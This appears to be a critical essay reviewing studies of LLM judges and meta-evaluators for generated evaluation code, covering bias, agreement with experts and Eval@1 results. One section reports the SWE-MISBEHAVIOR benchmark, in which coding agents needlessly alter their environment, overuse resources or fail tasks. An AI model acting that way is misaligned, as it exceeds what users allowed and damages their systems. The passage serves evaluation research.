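Opus and Sonnet are also both Claude models, and models from one family tend to judge alike. Anand found that five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers as correct or incorrect. The judges' accuracy rarely changed much with the design, but their leniency fell by 28.9 percentage points with detailed prompts and by up to 56.1 points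 with a different model. A GPT or Gemini model would therefore be a harder test of the meta-evaluator than Sonnet was. Zhou and colleagues list the all-Claude design as a limitation.

### Agreement between three runs of Opus

| | All three runs agree | Two runs agree, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 84.6% | 89.7% |
| Metric relevance | 79.5% | 86.3% |
| Requirement fulfilment | 75.0% | 83.3% |
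| Overall | 76.3% | 84.2% |

Zhou and colleagues compare the 76.3% with a random baseline of 33.3%, which makes their result look worse than it is. The correct baseline is 11.1%, because three runs that each chose among A, B and a tie with equal probability would all agree 3 × (1/3)³ of the time. The 33.3% figure is the probability that two such runs agree.

The assumption of equal probabilities makes it look much better than it is, because the three verdicts are nowhere near equally common. Suppose each run independently chose EvalAgent 80% of the time, a tie 10% and the baseline 10%. Then

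$$P(\text{three agree}) = 0.8^3 + 0.1^3 + 0.1^3 \approx 0.51, \qquad P(\text{two agree}) = 0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.66$$

Relative to this chance level, the pairwise agreement of 84.2% gives a chance-corrected coefficient of 0.54. When Sonnet wrote the evaluations, EvalAgent was the overall winner in 90% of comparisons with B4 and lost the other 10%, with no ties. If the three runs had the same split, chance agreement would rise to 73% for all three runs and 82% for pairs, and the coefficient would fall to 0.12. The paper doesn't give the split for the three runs, so the true coefficient could be anywhere between 0.12 and 0.54, or outside that range.

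The same problem affects the comparison between dimensions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that code quality was the most consistent because code offers concrete evidence. But code quality verdicts also tend to be lopsided, which raises the agreement expected by chance. If verdicts were distributed as in the main results against B4, two unrelated runs would agree 82% of the time on code quality and only 43% of the time on requirement fulfilment, so the lower raw figure for requirement fulfilment would show more agreement beyond chance. With the verdicts against B3, the chance levels are closer, at 59% and 44%, and code quality remains the more consistent of the two.

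There are no repeatability figures for plan quality or plan-code alignment, the dimensions on which Opus matched the experts least. If its verdict on a plan often changes from one run to the next, some of the mismatch is noise, and averaging several runs would reduce it. If the verdict is stable, Opus is consistently applying a different standard from the experts, and more runs won't help.

The repeat runs also cast some doubt on the best figure from the human study, the match on 39 of 40 overall winners. An agreement rate of 76.3% is impossible with 40 cases but fits 29 of 38, and the pairwise figure then implies that the three runs split two to one in each of the other nine. At least one run must have differed from the experts in each of those nine cases, which makes at least nine mismatches in 114 verdicts. The runs could therefore match the experts at most 92% of the time on average.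 This limit applies only if the repeat runs used the pairs that the experts judged. They may instead have used a baseline without a plan, which would explain the missing plan dimensions.

Repeated runs are most useful for finding close cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small GPT models compared the same pairs of answers 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. For half the questions this share was about 5% or less, but for more than a quarter it exceeded 20%. A majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. Those pairs were deliberately close, and a meta-evaluator that reads whole folders is too slow to run 11 times routinely. Three runs would be a sensible minimum, and a split vote would suggest that the pipelines are too close to call.

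### Presentation order

Order bias can be severe. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families compare answers in both orders. The winner changed in 55.4% of pairs overall and in 78.8% for Gemma 2. Random noise alone could reverse at most half the verdicts, so these judges were responding to the order itself.

Those models date from 2024, and newer ones generally do better. *Reliability without Validity* measures position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of wins for the first answer when every pair is shown in both orders. The bias was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.5 for Sonnet 4.6 and 4.1 for Haiku 4.5. Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias, at 19.2 points, and also the highest test-retest reliability of the judges tested, at 0.992. It gave almost the same verdicts every time, so it also repeated its strong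 preference for one position.

A judge with little order bias on one task can have a strong bias on another. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Haiku 4.5 compared summaries from the SummEval dataset. Swapping the order of the summaries affected its answer in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these it chose the second summary both times, and in one it chose the first both times. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found hardly any order bias in Haiku 4.5 but a marked bias in two stronger models. They estimate that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 would choose the first of two equally good answers about 80% of the time, although the Opus figure comes from a single set of answers. Both models still identified the best answers perfectly, because large differences in quality outweighed the order bias.

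The experts saw the two pipelines in random order, but Zhou and colleagues don't say whether the model did. If EvalAgent was always A or always B, repeating the run wouldn't reveal an order bias, and neither would switching to Sonnet if Sonnet has the same bias. Order can hardly explain EvalAgent's overall lead, since the experts also preferred EvalAgent, but it could easily have decided some of the closer verdicts. A rerun with the labels swapped would show how many.

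### Length

Xu and colleagues tested whether judges prefer longer answers. They used answers containing true and false statements, some terse and others with an empty but authoritative-sounding clause added to each statement. When the content was equally good, GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer every time. It penalized obvious filler, so it was responding to apparent substance. On a scale where 0 means no preference and positive values mean a preference for elaborated answers, Llama 3.1 8B scored +1.78, Sonnet 4.6 +0.46, Opus 4.8 +0.05 and Haiku 4.5 −0.50. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no relation between length and verdict in any of its 21 judges, with correlations of about 0.01 or less.

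A strong judge therefore probably needs little warning against favoring long answers, and the meta-evaluator's warning about length may have side effects. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that small additions to the prompt, including cues about verbosity or authority, shifted judges' verdicts on generated code, code repairs and tests. Accuracy rose sharply when the cue pointed to the right answer and collapsed when it pointed to the wrong one, especially on hard items. So the warning could have replaced a small preference for long pipelines with a larger preference for short ones.

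The published comparisons can't show whether this happened, and more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. Xu and colleagues explain why with a standard model of pairwise judging:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

Here *θ* is an item's quality, *x* is its length or elaboration, *c* is the judge's preference for length, and *κ* is its preference for the item it sees first. The function *σ* turns the sum into a probability. For any number *δ*, adding *δx* to the quality of every item and subtracting *δ* from *c* leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because the changes cancel. A judge biased toward short items and a judge that correctly rates the short items as better can therefore produce identical data. Xu and colleagues made 26 times as many comparisons and still gained no information about *c*.

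Showing the judge the same content at two lengths avoids this problem. The quality terms cancel, leaving only *c* and *κ*, and swapping the order separates them. For evaluation pipelines, someone could delete the unused report generators and test files from a B4 evaluation, leave its metrics unchanged, and have the model compare the two versions. The trimmed version should win on code quality. If it also won on metric relevance, even though the metrics were the same, the preference for short code would be affecting a dimension unrelated to code length.

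Correcting for length can help, but it can also do harm. On one set of adversarial answer pairs, where the worse answer was often longer, Xu and colleagues used human labels to adjust for length and format, and the judge's agreement with those labels rose from 58% to 86%. On SummEval, where people tended to rate longer summaries higher, a length correction reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%. The warning in the meta-evaluator's prompt is also a length correction. It helps if the extra length of B4's evaluations is mostly waste and hurts if some of it comes from useful checks.

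### Preference for a model's own work

Judges also tend to favour their own outputs and those of related models. This bias is hard to measure because a good model's answers should win on quality alone. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. For example, they checked whether answers from a Qwen model did better with a Qwen judge than with judges from the other three families. Judges from all four families favoured models from their own family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. A simpler method, which compares how one judge treats each family, would have put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

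Detailed criteria don't remove judges' preference for their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used criteria that a program could check. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the output was their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions. Judges placed answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. Their preference for their own answers was 1.22 positions with a rubric and 1.26 without one.

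After controlling for answer quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own answers too highly, while two weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found modest leniency towards the judge's own family in a group of three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the same Claude model wrote both pipelines in each comparison, so a general preference for Claude's work couldn't favour either side. This makes it the best controlled of the three biases, but some of it may remain. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, word for word, as other text, and this familiarity statistically accounted for 61% of the preference for it. B4's code is what Claude writes without guidance, while EvalAgent's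 follows templates. If Opus favours familiar text, that could help B4, and EvalAgent's real lead would then be larger than reported.

Because Opus and Sonnet are related, Opus may also overlook the kinds of mistake that Sonnet tends to make. If both pipelines contain such a mistake, it doesn't change the verdict, so the comparison can't reveal it. A team that compares a Claude-written evaluation with a GPT-written one can't rely on a shared author to cancel out the judge's bias. It should use a judge from a third family, as *LLM-based Code Evaluation for Fairness* did by reserving Gemma, Granite and DeepSeek for judging and using other models as the agents.

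### Are the five dimensions really separate?

A rubric with several criteria is useful only if the judge applies each of them and bases the overall verdict on the results. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. Four judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. In a regression, the five criteria left 26% of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% for QwQ-32B and 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. When DeepSeek judged without its reasoning mode, the figure was around 90%. These judges were evidently deciding partly on grounds that the rubric didn't mention.

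Most pairs of criteria also had rank correlations above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges couldn't tell the criteria apart. That is plausible for style and correctness, although some correlation is natural, since a model that answers correctly usually answers completely too. The benchmark then converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess that gives each competitor a single number. After the conversion, the criteria seemed to explain almost all of the variation, and the ranking looked precise because the conversion had discarded the inconsistencies.

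The meta-evaluator's scoring formula largely avoids the first problem, because the overall winner is calculated from the five verdicts. It doesn't prevent the second, because Opus could still form a general impression of a pipeline and fill in the five verdicts to match, in which case the weights would hardly matter. The published totals suggest that Opus doesn't simply do this. With Sonnet 4.5 as the writer, Opus gave EvalAgent 34 wins over B4 on metric relevance but only 15 wins and 21 ties on requirement fulfilment. Metric relevance and code quality are harder to tell apart because their totals are almost identical, with 34 wins, 2 ties and 4 losses on metric relevance and 36 wins, 2 ties and 2 losses on code quality. The verdicts for each case would show whether EvalAgent lost on both dimensions in the same few cases, but Zhou and colleagues report only totals.

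### A rubric that matches the system's instructions

Any fault in the rubric would affect the scores of even a perfectly repeatable and unbiased judge. The rubric used here favours many of the things that EvalAgent is instructed to do.

| EvalAgent's instructions | What earns a win in the rubric |
|---|---|
| Two to four key metrics, or one to two if the user has no specific requirement | Covering the essentials with less noise |
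| A distinct aspect of behaviour for each metric | Less redundancy |
| 200 to 400 lines of code in two to four files | Fewer files and shorter code for the same function |
| No unnecessary abstractions | No over-engineering |
| Follow the plan exactly | No mismatches and no unplanned features |
| A plan template with set sections | A complete plan structure |

B4 received none of these instructions, so it was judged partly on brevity without being told to be brief, while EvalAgent was told from the start. This needn't involve bad faith, since Zhou and colleagues believe that good evaluations are short and focused, and they built that belief into both the system and the test. But EvalAgent's wins then partly show that it followed its instructions, which may or may not lead to better evaluations.

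The results by type of requirement are consistent with this concern. Against B4, EvalAgent's win rate was 97.4% when the requirement was generic and 79.5% when it was specific. A generic requirement leaves little to judge by except the rubric's standard of a good evaluation, which EvalAgent shares. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to EvalAgent's built-in knowledge of evaluation, which they say matters most when the user gives no guidance. Both explanations could be true. However, EvalAgent also won 15 cases and lost four on requirement fulfilment, which depends less on brevity than the other dimensions do, though it too favours a focused implementation. The overlap with the rubric is therefore unlikely to account for EvalAgent's whole lead.

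The experts used the same rubric as the model, so their verdicts don't settle the matter. Their near-perfect agreement with one another shows that trained people apply the rubric in the same way, and the model's match with them on overall winners shows that it can often reach the same result. Nobody asked the experts which evaluation they would prefer for their own agent, so we don't know whether their preferences would have matched their verdicts.

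There is a good case for rewarding concision. Someone has to read an evaluation before trusting its scores and maintain it as the agent changes, and both are much easier when the code is short. EvalAgent's code also worked on the first attempt more often than B4's, a result that doesn't depend on the rubric. On this view, the system and the rubric overlap because both reflect what developers want.

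That argument applies to B4's unused code, but not to an extra metric that catches a real fault, such as a mistake with loyalty points. The rubric rewards covering the essentials, but when the requirement is generic, the judge has to work out what is essential.

A few experiments could resolve most of this. The easiest is to give B4 the same targets for metrics, lines and files that EvalAgent has, in a paragraph of plain text, and repeat the comparison. The targets explain most of EvalAgent's lead if B4 then wins about half the cases, whereas a large remaining lead would mean that the rest of EvalAgent's guidance also matters.

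Another option is to have new experts judge the same 40 pairs without a rubric and choose the evaluation they would use. Removing the rubric may affect the results less than one would expect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, language-model judges preferred the same answer with and without a rubric in 91.5% of pairs, although that rubric wasn't designed alongside one of the competitors.

The most direct evidence would come from running both evaluations on working agents and on versions with known faults. Researchers could break each agent in several ways, such as by making the hotel agent ignore dates or miscalculate points. The better evaluation is the one whose scores drop when the agent gets worse. If EvalAgent's few metrics detected as many faults as B4's dozen, the preference for brevity would be justified. If they missed faults that B4 detected, the rubric would be rewarding the wrong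 thing, even if experts and models applied it consistently.

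## Agreement with experts on code and on single verdicts

A meta-evaluator has to decide whether evaluation code does what it should and whether its graders will reach sound verdicts. Researchers have tested language models on each task separately, mostly with larger samples than the 40 comparisons behind Opus 4.5's 72.5% agreement with experts on code quality. The results range from judges that agree with an expert about as well as a second expert would to judges that do no better than chance, sometimes within the same study.

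### Code with and without a reference answer

The most objective way to measure whether a judge can read code is to compare its verdicts with test results. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, did this with eight models judging 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, most of them written by the same models. The judges saw a description of the task but no correct solution, and a meta-evaluator reading a new metric is in the same position. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.21 with the tests for Java and 0.10 for Python. It accepted half of the faulty Java functions and rejected more than half of the working Python ones.

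The researchers examined a sample of mistakes from all eight judges. When a judge accepted faulty code, it had missed a bug in 37% of cases, lacked information about the rest of the project in 32%, and been given an ambiguous task description in 27%. A third of the wrong rejections were due to hallucinations, such as criticism of statements that weren't in the function. Missing context can't explain all the mistakes, since the judges did no better on functions that needed only the standard library.

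Crupi and colleagues also report that judges systematically underrate code written by people, which would matter to anyone comparing a hand-written evaluation with a generated one. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions. But the researchers had already dropped every problem whose human solution failed its tests, so a judge could only err on this group by rejecting good code. Many of the model-written functions were faulty, which meant a judge could also err by accepting them. Even an impartial judge would therefore seem biased against people on this measure. Some real bias may remain, because GPT-4-turbo rejected only 28% of working Java functions overall, but the human solutions also covered the harder problems, which could explain the difference.

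In another experiment, researchers took 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had correctly accepted. They put a bug into one copy of each and rewrote another copy without changing its behaviour, for instance by turning one kind of loop into another. Both models rejected at least 88% of the buggy copies, but GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless rewrites in Java and 36% in Python. It can evidently detect bugs, but its verdict also depends on how the code is written.

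Judges have done much better when they could compare the code with a correct solution, although the studies differ in other ways too. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWE-Judge, which runs the small model GPT-4o mini with several prompts. The model scores the code directly with one prompt and reconsiders its score with another. With the others, it compares the code with the solution, writes tests and predicts whether the code would pass them, or lists what makes the solution correct and looks for the same properties in the code. SWE-Judge tries all 57 possible combinations of prompts on ten examples with human scores, keeps the combination that correlates best with the human scores, and averages the scores from those prompts.

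On 189 patches from automatic bug-fixing tools, SWE-Judge had an average kappa of 0.67 with individual developers, compared with 0.60 between developers. When SWE-Judge averaged all its prompts instead of using ten human scores to choose among them, its correlation with the combined human verdict fell from 0.78 to 0.61.

Its results on short Python snippets from the CoNaLa dataset also look close to human level, with a kappa of 0.24 against 0.26 between developers, but the developers' own agreement was very low. This is partly because they graded the snippets from 0 to 4, whereas the patches had only two grades, and ordinary kappa ignores how close two grades are.

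### Code that is almost right

*FLOWSTEP* (Huang, Lin and Kashiwa, 2026) studied generated shell commands for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. It took 350 commands that differed from the developer's, and two of its authors labelled each one correct, almost correct or incorrect. A command that differs can still be correct, since "pip install" and "pip3 install" often do the same thing. The two authors' labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82. The best of five judges, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reached 0.70 against the final labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about 0.65.

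Most disagreements were over commands that people had labelled "almost correct", meaning they needed a small fix. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models also tended to downgrade correct commands to "almost correct". A mostly sound metric with one flaw is the same kind of case, and a single flaw can decide the meta-evaluator's verdict on code quality.

Huang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can assess what a script does rather than how closely its text matches the original. Their figures only weakly support this. ROUGE, a simple measure of text overlap with the original command, had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with the human labels. The best judge had 0.70, and only two of the ten combinations of judge and prompt beat ROUGE. A judge does return a usable verdict, whereas someone using ROUGE would have to decide which score counts as correct.

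### Descriptions of code

Agreement falls furthest when judges grade prose about code. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, had two experts grade 450 model outputs from 1 to 5, with 150 outputs for each of three tasks. These are the Spearman correlations:

| | Between the two experts | GPT-4o with the experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code into another language | 0.83 | 0.71 |
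| Writing a function | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Summarizing code | 0.74 | 0.25 |

The experts agreed with each other about as well on summaries as on functions, so the subjectivity of summaries can't explain why GPT-4o's correlation fell by more than half. A likelier reason is that GPT-4o judged summaries by a different standard. The task called for a brief statement of what the code does, but many models explained the code step by step, and GPT-4o rated those explanations highly. It gave one such summary 5 out of 5, while the experts' average was 2.75. Unlike GPT-4o, the experts also had a reference summary.

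Crupi and colleagues got better results on summaries by grading separate criteria. Nine people graded 1,163 summaries, with three people grading each one, and the median grade was the reference. On how completely a summary covered the code, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median was 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python, compared with 0.81 and 0.69 among the human graders. On conciseness, its alpha was lower, at 0.40 and 0.36, compared with 0.58 and 0.57 among the human graders.

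GPT-4-turbo agreed less with the human graders when it was given their detailed instructions. Its alpha for conciseness fell to 0.20 for Java and 0.03 for Python. *Trace2Eval* reports a similar problem with its judge.

Some human labels are too inconsistent to test a judge against. On an older set of code summaries, SWE-Judge's agreement with individual developers had a kappa of 0.05, while the developers' agreement with one another had a kappa of 0.16. Crupi and colleagues had considered what appears to be the same collection, in which 226 developers graded the same three criteria, but rejected it because the developers agreed so little.

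### Choosing the better of two answers

Wang and colleagues also had judges compare pairs of outputs, as the meta-evaluator does. A judge could choose either output or declare a tie, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The best judge was right in 65% of comparisons for translated code, 55% for functions and 42% for summaries.

They add that the most accurate judges were very inconsistent. When the order of the two outputs was reversed, the best judge of translations reportedly gave the same verdict for only 21% of pairs. That figure can't be right, because the judge compared 150 pairs in both orders and was correct in 196 of the 300 comparisons. If its verdict had stayed the same for only 32 pairs, it could have been correct at most twice for each of those and once for each of the other 118, which makes at most 182 correct comparisons.

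The consistency figures may count how often the judge chose the same *position* in both orders, in which case lower would be better. This would also explain why Llama 2, which was barely better than guessing, had the highest figure, 79%, since a weak judge often chooses whichever answer comes first. The low accuracy is still a reason for caution about pairwise judging of code, but the consistency figures aren't.

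### Long logs and rare events

Checking an agent's log involves a different difficulty, because the evidence may be spread over hundreds of steps. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, had three annotators check 200 runs of coding agents for four kinds of misbehaviour, and compared three judges with the majority label. The two strongest judges by raw agreement had these results:

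| What the judge had to detect | Gemini 3 Flash: raw agreement | Kappa | Claude Sonnet 4.5: raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading too few or too many files | 96.5% | 0.85 | 85.0% | 0.08 |
| Failing to carry out the task | 72.0% | 0.37 | 68.5% | −0.12 |
| Needless changes to the software environment | 92.5% | −0.01 | 98.0% | −0.01 |
| Excessive use of resources | 93.5% | −0.02 | 98.0% | −0.01 |

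Do and colleagues describe agreement as strong on everything except whether the agent carried out its task. They attribute this exception to the judge having to follow every action through a long log and decide whether the combined result met the requirements. To check which files the agent read, a judge only has to compare the log with a list. This is a sensible explanation for Gemini's results, although Claude's kappa of 0.08 shows that a judge can also fail at the simpler file check.

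The last two rows don't show strong agreement. Do and colleagues explain the kappas near zero by the rarity of these violations. The published percentages and kappas imply that the human majority found needless changes to the environment in one run and excessive use of resources in three. They also imply that Gemini flagged 14 runs for the first violation and 10 for the second, and missed all four that the people had found. A judge that never flagged anything would have had 99.5% and 98.5% raw agreement.

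Four positive cases are far too few to show whether a judge can detect these problems. But most of Gemini's flags in this sample were false alarms, and Gemini also produced the benchmark's published rates for both violations, including a finding that an agent damaged its environment in 53% of runs on one group of tasks. If most of its flags in the full benchmark are also false alarms, such rates may be much too high.

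### Comparing coefficients across studies

The table shows why these results can't be ranked to conclude that judges are better at, say, shell commands than patches. For each kind of material, it gives the best judge under the study's main prompt or method.

| Material | Measure | Judge with humans | Humans with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches (Zhou, Kim and colleagues) | Cohen's kappa | 0.67 | 0.60 |
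| Python snippets (Zhou, Kim and colleagues) | Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Shell commands (Huang and colleagues) | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Translated code (Wang and colleagues) | Spearman's ρ | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Code summaries (Wang and colleagues) | Spearman's ρ | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Completeness of Java summaries (Crupi and colleagues) | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.58 | 0.81 |

The choice of measure alone can make agreement look weak or strong. On the Python snippets, SWE-Judge had a kappa of 0.24 with individual developers but a correlation of about 0.7 with their combined grades. The choice of items also affects agreement. Huang and colleagues left out every command that exactly matched the original. These are the easiest to judge, so including them would probably have raised the judges' raw agreement. The studies also used different models, most of which are now well out of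 date.

The difference between the last two columns is more informative than either column alone, because it compares judges and people on the same items. But it slightly favors most judges, because every study except SWE-Judge's compared the judge with a combined human label.

### A panel that filters verdicts

*Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* tests the other skill, judging a grader. GPT-4o-mini first compared 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, where the correct choice is known, and 61.7% of its verdicts were right. The meta-judge's job was to pick out the right ones without seeing the key. It works as follows:

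1. *Rubric.* A person drafts a basic rubric, and GPT-4 expands it into seven criteria with weights. Accuracy and logical soundness get 20% each, completeness and relevance 15% each, and fairness, clarity and impact 10% each.
2. *Scoring.* Several language models, the scoring agents, read the question, both answers, the verdict and the judge's explanation. Each agent scores the verdict from 1 to 5 on every criterion.
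3. *Totals.* Each agent's total is the weighted sum of its scores, $S_i = \sum_j w_j s_{ij}$, where *w_j* is the weight of criterion *j* and *s_ij* is agent *i*'s score on it.
4. *Aggregation.* The system averages the totals, takes a vote on whether they exceed a threshold, or has the agents discuss the verdict and revise their scores.
5. *Selection.* The system keeps verdicts that score above 4.5 and discards the rest.

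The threshold is high. A verdict that scores 5 for accuracy, soundness and relevance and 4 for everything else totals 4.55 and just passes. If the soundness score drops to 4, the total falls to 4.35 and the system rejects the verdict.

| Method | Share of kept verdicts that were right |
|---|---|
| No filter | 61.7% |
| One agent with a one-sentence rubric | 68.9% |
| Discussion | 72.6% |
| Average | 75.6% |
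| Vote | 77.3% |

Discussion did worst of the three panel methods, possibly because the agents' opinions converged, which removed the benefit of a second view. Detailed scores also seem to help. When a single agent judged only whether a verdict was correct, the share was between 61.6% and 63.4%, hardly better than with no filter.

The abstract of *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* mentions three agents, but the panel in the results had two, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With two models, a majority vote requires unanimity. A stricter rule tends to raise precision, the share of kept verdicts that are right, but to keep fewer verdicts. The results tables don't show how many verdicts were kept. On coding questions, where precision reached 85.7%, the panel kept at most 28 verdicts and possibly as few as seven, six of them right.

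Precision also doesn't count the correct verdicts that the filter discards. This is acceptable when collecting good training examples for a judge, one use the paper proposes. It is more of a problem in an evaluation pipeline, where every discarded verdict leaves part of the agent's behaviour without a score. The missing scores are probably mostly for hard cases, which may be the ones the developer most wants to know about.

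Silva and colleagues survey several other designs. Some meta-judges read a pool of verdicts and either select the best one or write their own. Larger and more varied pools reduced order bias, though overall consistency sometimes fell slightly. In Meta-Rewarding, a single Llama model writes answers, judges them, and judges its own judgments to produce training data for itself. Its win rate on a chatbot benchmark rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. However, an order bias remained despite the researchers' attempts to remove it, and it had blocked further gains by the third round.

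### The regress of judges

If a judge needs a meta-judge, the meta-judge would seem to need one too, and so on. Silva and colleagues think stacking models this way has limited value, because the models share similar biases and mostly check whether a judgment is consistent rather than whether it is true. They recommend using meta-judges to complement careful evaluation and keeping people involved, especially where a task is subtle or depends on values.

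A little arithmetic shows when an extra layer helps. Suppose a filter keeps right verdicts *r* times as often as wrong ones. Then

$$\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\ \text{after filtering} = r \times \frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\ \text{before filtering}$$

The panel raised the share of right verdicts from 61.7% to 77.3%, so the ratio of right to wrong went from 1.6 to 3.4, and *r* was about 2.1. A second filter that was just as good and made unrelated mistakes would raise the share to about 88%. If it made exactly the same mistakes as the first, it would keep every verdict the first kept, so its *r* would be 1 and the share would stay at 77.3%.

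Real filters fall at both ends of this range. In another experiment in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, the first judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was right 50.3% of the time. When it reviewed its own verdicts, the share rose only to 51.8%, so *r* was about 1.06. When GPT-4o reviewed them with a better rubric, the share rose to 67.8% and *r* was again about 2.1. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using a different model, a stronger model or a better rubric. Self-review worked better in the single-agent method in the table above, where GPT-4o-mini reviewed its own verdicts and *r* was about 1.4.

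The regress of models checking models can stop at any level where someone has an answer key. JudgeBench's labels, for example, already show how many of the panel's kept verdicts are right, so no third model is needed to check the panel. *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* argues that such labels are better than human opinion on difficult factual and logical questions, where people also make mistakes. A team could check a grader in its own pipeline the same way by writing a few dozen cases with known answers.

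This reply works for single verdicts but not for whole pipelines, which have no answer key. Adding another model to review the meta-evaluator would not solve that problem, and someone would still have to compare the new model's verdicts with experts' verdicts.

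## Testing an evaluation by running it

A developer can check some things about an evaluation pipeline by running it, without asking a model or an expert to judge it. Running it shows whether the code works. If a trusted benchmark already measures the same skill, the developer can also compare scores to see whether the new evaluation ranks AI systems in the same order. So far, generated evaluations often fail both checks.

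### What counts as a working evaluation

The usual measure for generated code, Pass@1, is the share of programs that pass a set of unit tests on the first attempt. A newly written evaluation has no such tests, so for Eval@1 Zhou and colleagues require meaningful results instead. An evaluation that runs still fails if it does any of the following:

- It gives uninformative scores, such as the same value for every run of the agent, or zero on everything.
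- It works from synthetic, mocked or hardcoded data instead of records of the real agent.
- It treats the agent's predictions as the correct answers. An evaluation of the hotel agent that did this would accept whatever hotels the agent returned and give it full marks every time.

| | Sonnet 4.5 as writer | Haiku 4.5 as writer | Generic requirement | Specific requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalAgent | 65.0% | 62.5% | 65.0% | 62.5% |
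| B1 (single prompt) | 17.5% | 15.0% | 7.5% | 25.0% |
| B2 (source code only) | 60.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| B3 (traces, no plan) | 35.0% | 17.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| B4 (traces and plan) | 30.0% | 32.5% | 30.0% | 32.5% |

Each figure covers 40 cases, and the last two columns combine both writers. With Sonnet, EvalAgent produced 26 working evaluations, B2 produced 24, and B4 produced 12. Even with EvalAgent, a developer would have to debug about a third of the evaluations before getting a usable score.

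Eval@1 is less objective than it looks, because somebody had to decide which results were meaningful. Zhou and colleagues don't say who decided, how many people or models were involved, or whether they knew which method had written the code. A script could check for constant scores, but "uninformative" leaves room for judgement. Zhou and colleagues also seem to have broken their own rules at least once. They write that B2's advantage over B3 is "inflated" by evaluations that ran on unit-test stubs instead of the real agent. By their definition those evaluations should have failed, so B2's 60% is probably too high. They also don't separate the baselines' crashes from their empty results, so readers can't recalculate the scores with only crashes counted as failures.

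### The number of metrics and current documentation

In a separate test with Sonnet, Zhou and colleagues told three of the methods how many metrics to write.

| | 1 metric | 3 metrics | 5 metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalAgent | 60% | 55% | 65% |
| B3 | 55% | 50% | 30% |
| B4 | 50% | 55% | 40% |

Their explanation is that each metric adds its own code for reading traces, so each one brings another chance of failure. But if B3's metrics failed independently, its success rate of 55% with one metric would fall to 17% with three and 5% with five. The actual rates were 50% and 30%, so most failures must affect the whole evaluation at once, as a mistake in shared setup code would. The percentages are multiples of five, which suggests 20 cases per cell. If so, EvalAgent leads B4 by five cases at five metrics, and it improves by two cases from three metrics to five.

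B4 reached 55% when told to write three metrics, the same as EvalAgent, but only 30% when it chose the number of metrics itself. (Under the generic requirement it chose 12 on average.) So telling the assistant to write three metrics may be enough for much of the improvement in running that seemed to require a whole package of evaluation skills. Zhou and colleagues report only Eval@1 for this test, so it doesn't show whether the meta-evaluator would have rated the shorter evaluations any higher.

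Current documentation made a much bigger difference. When Zhou and colleagues removed Context7, the service that fetches it, EvalAgent's Eval@1 fell from 65% to 20% with Sonnet and from 62.5% to 47.5% with Haiku. The most common fault was a missing prefix. Code that calls a judge model through Amazon's Bedrock service must put "bedrock/" before the model's name, and Sonnet left it out when it didn't have the documentation.

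EvalAgent scored 20% with all its other skills, worse than B3 and B4, which had none. This is probably because its templates steer the model towards DeepEval, an evaluation library that changes often, and towards metrics that call a judge model. The hollow metrics described earlier, such as keyword counts, need neither, so less can break and they are the easiest to run.

### Why the code failed

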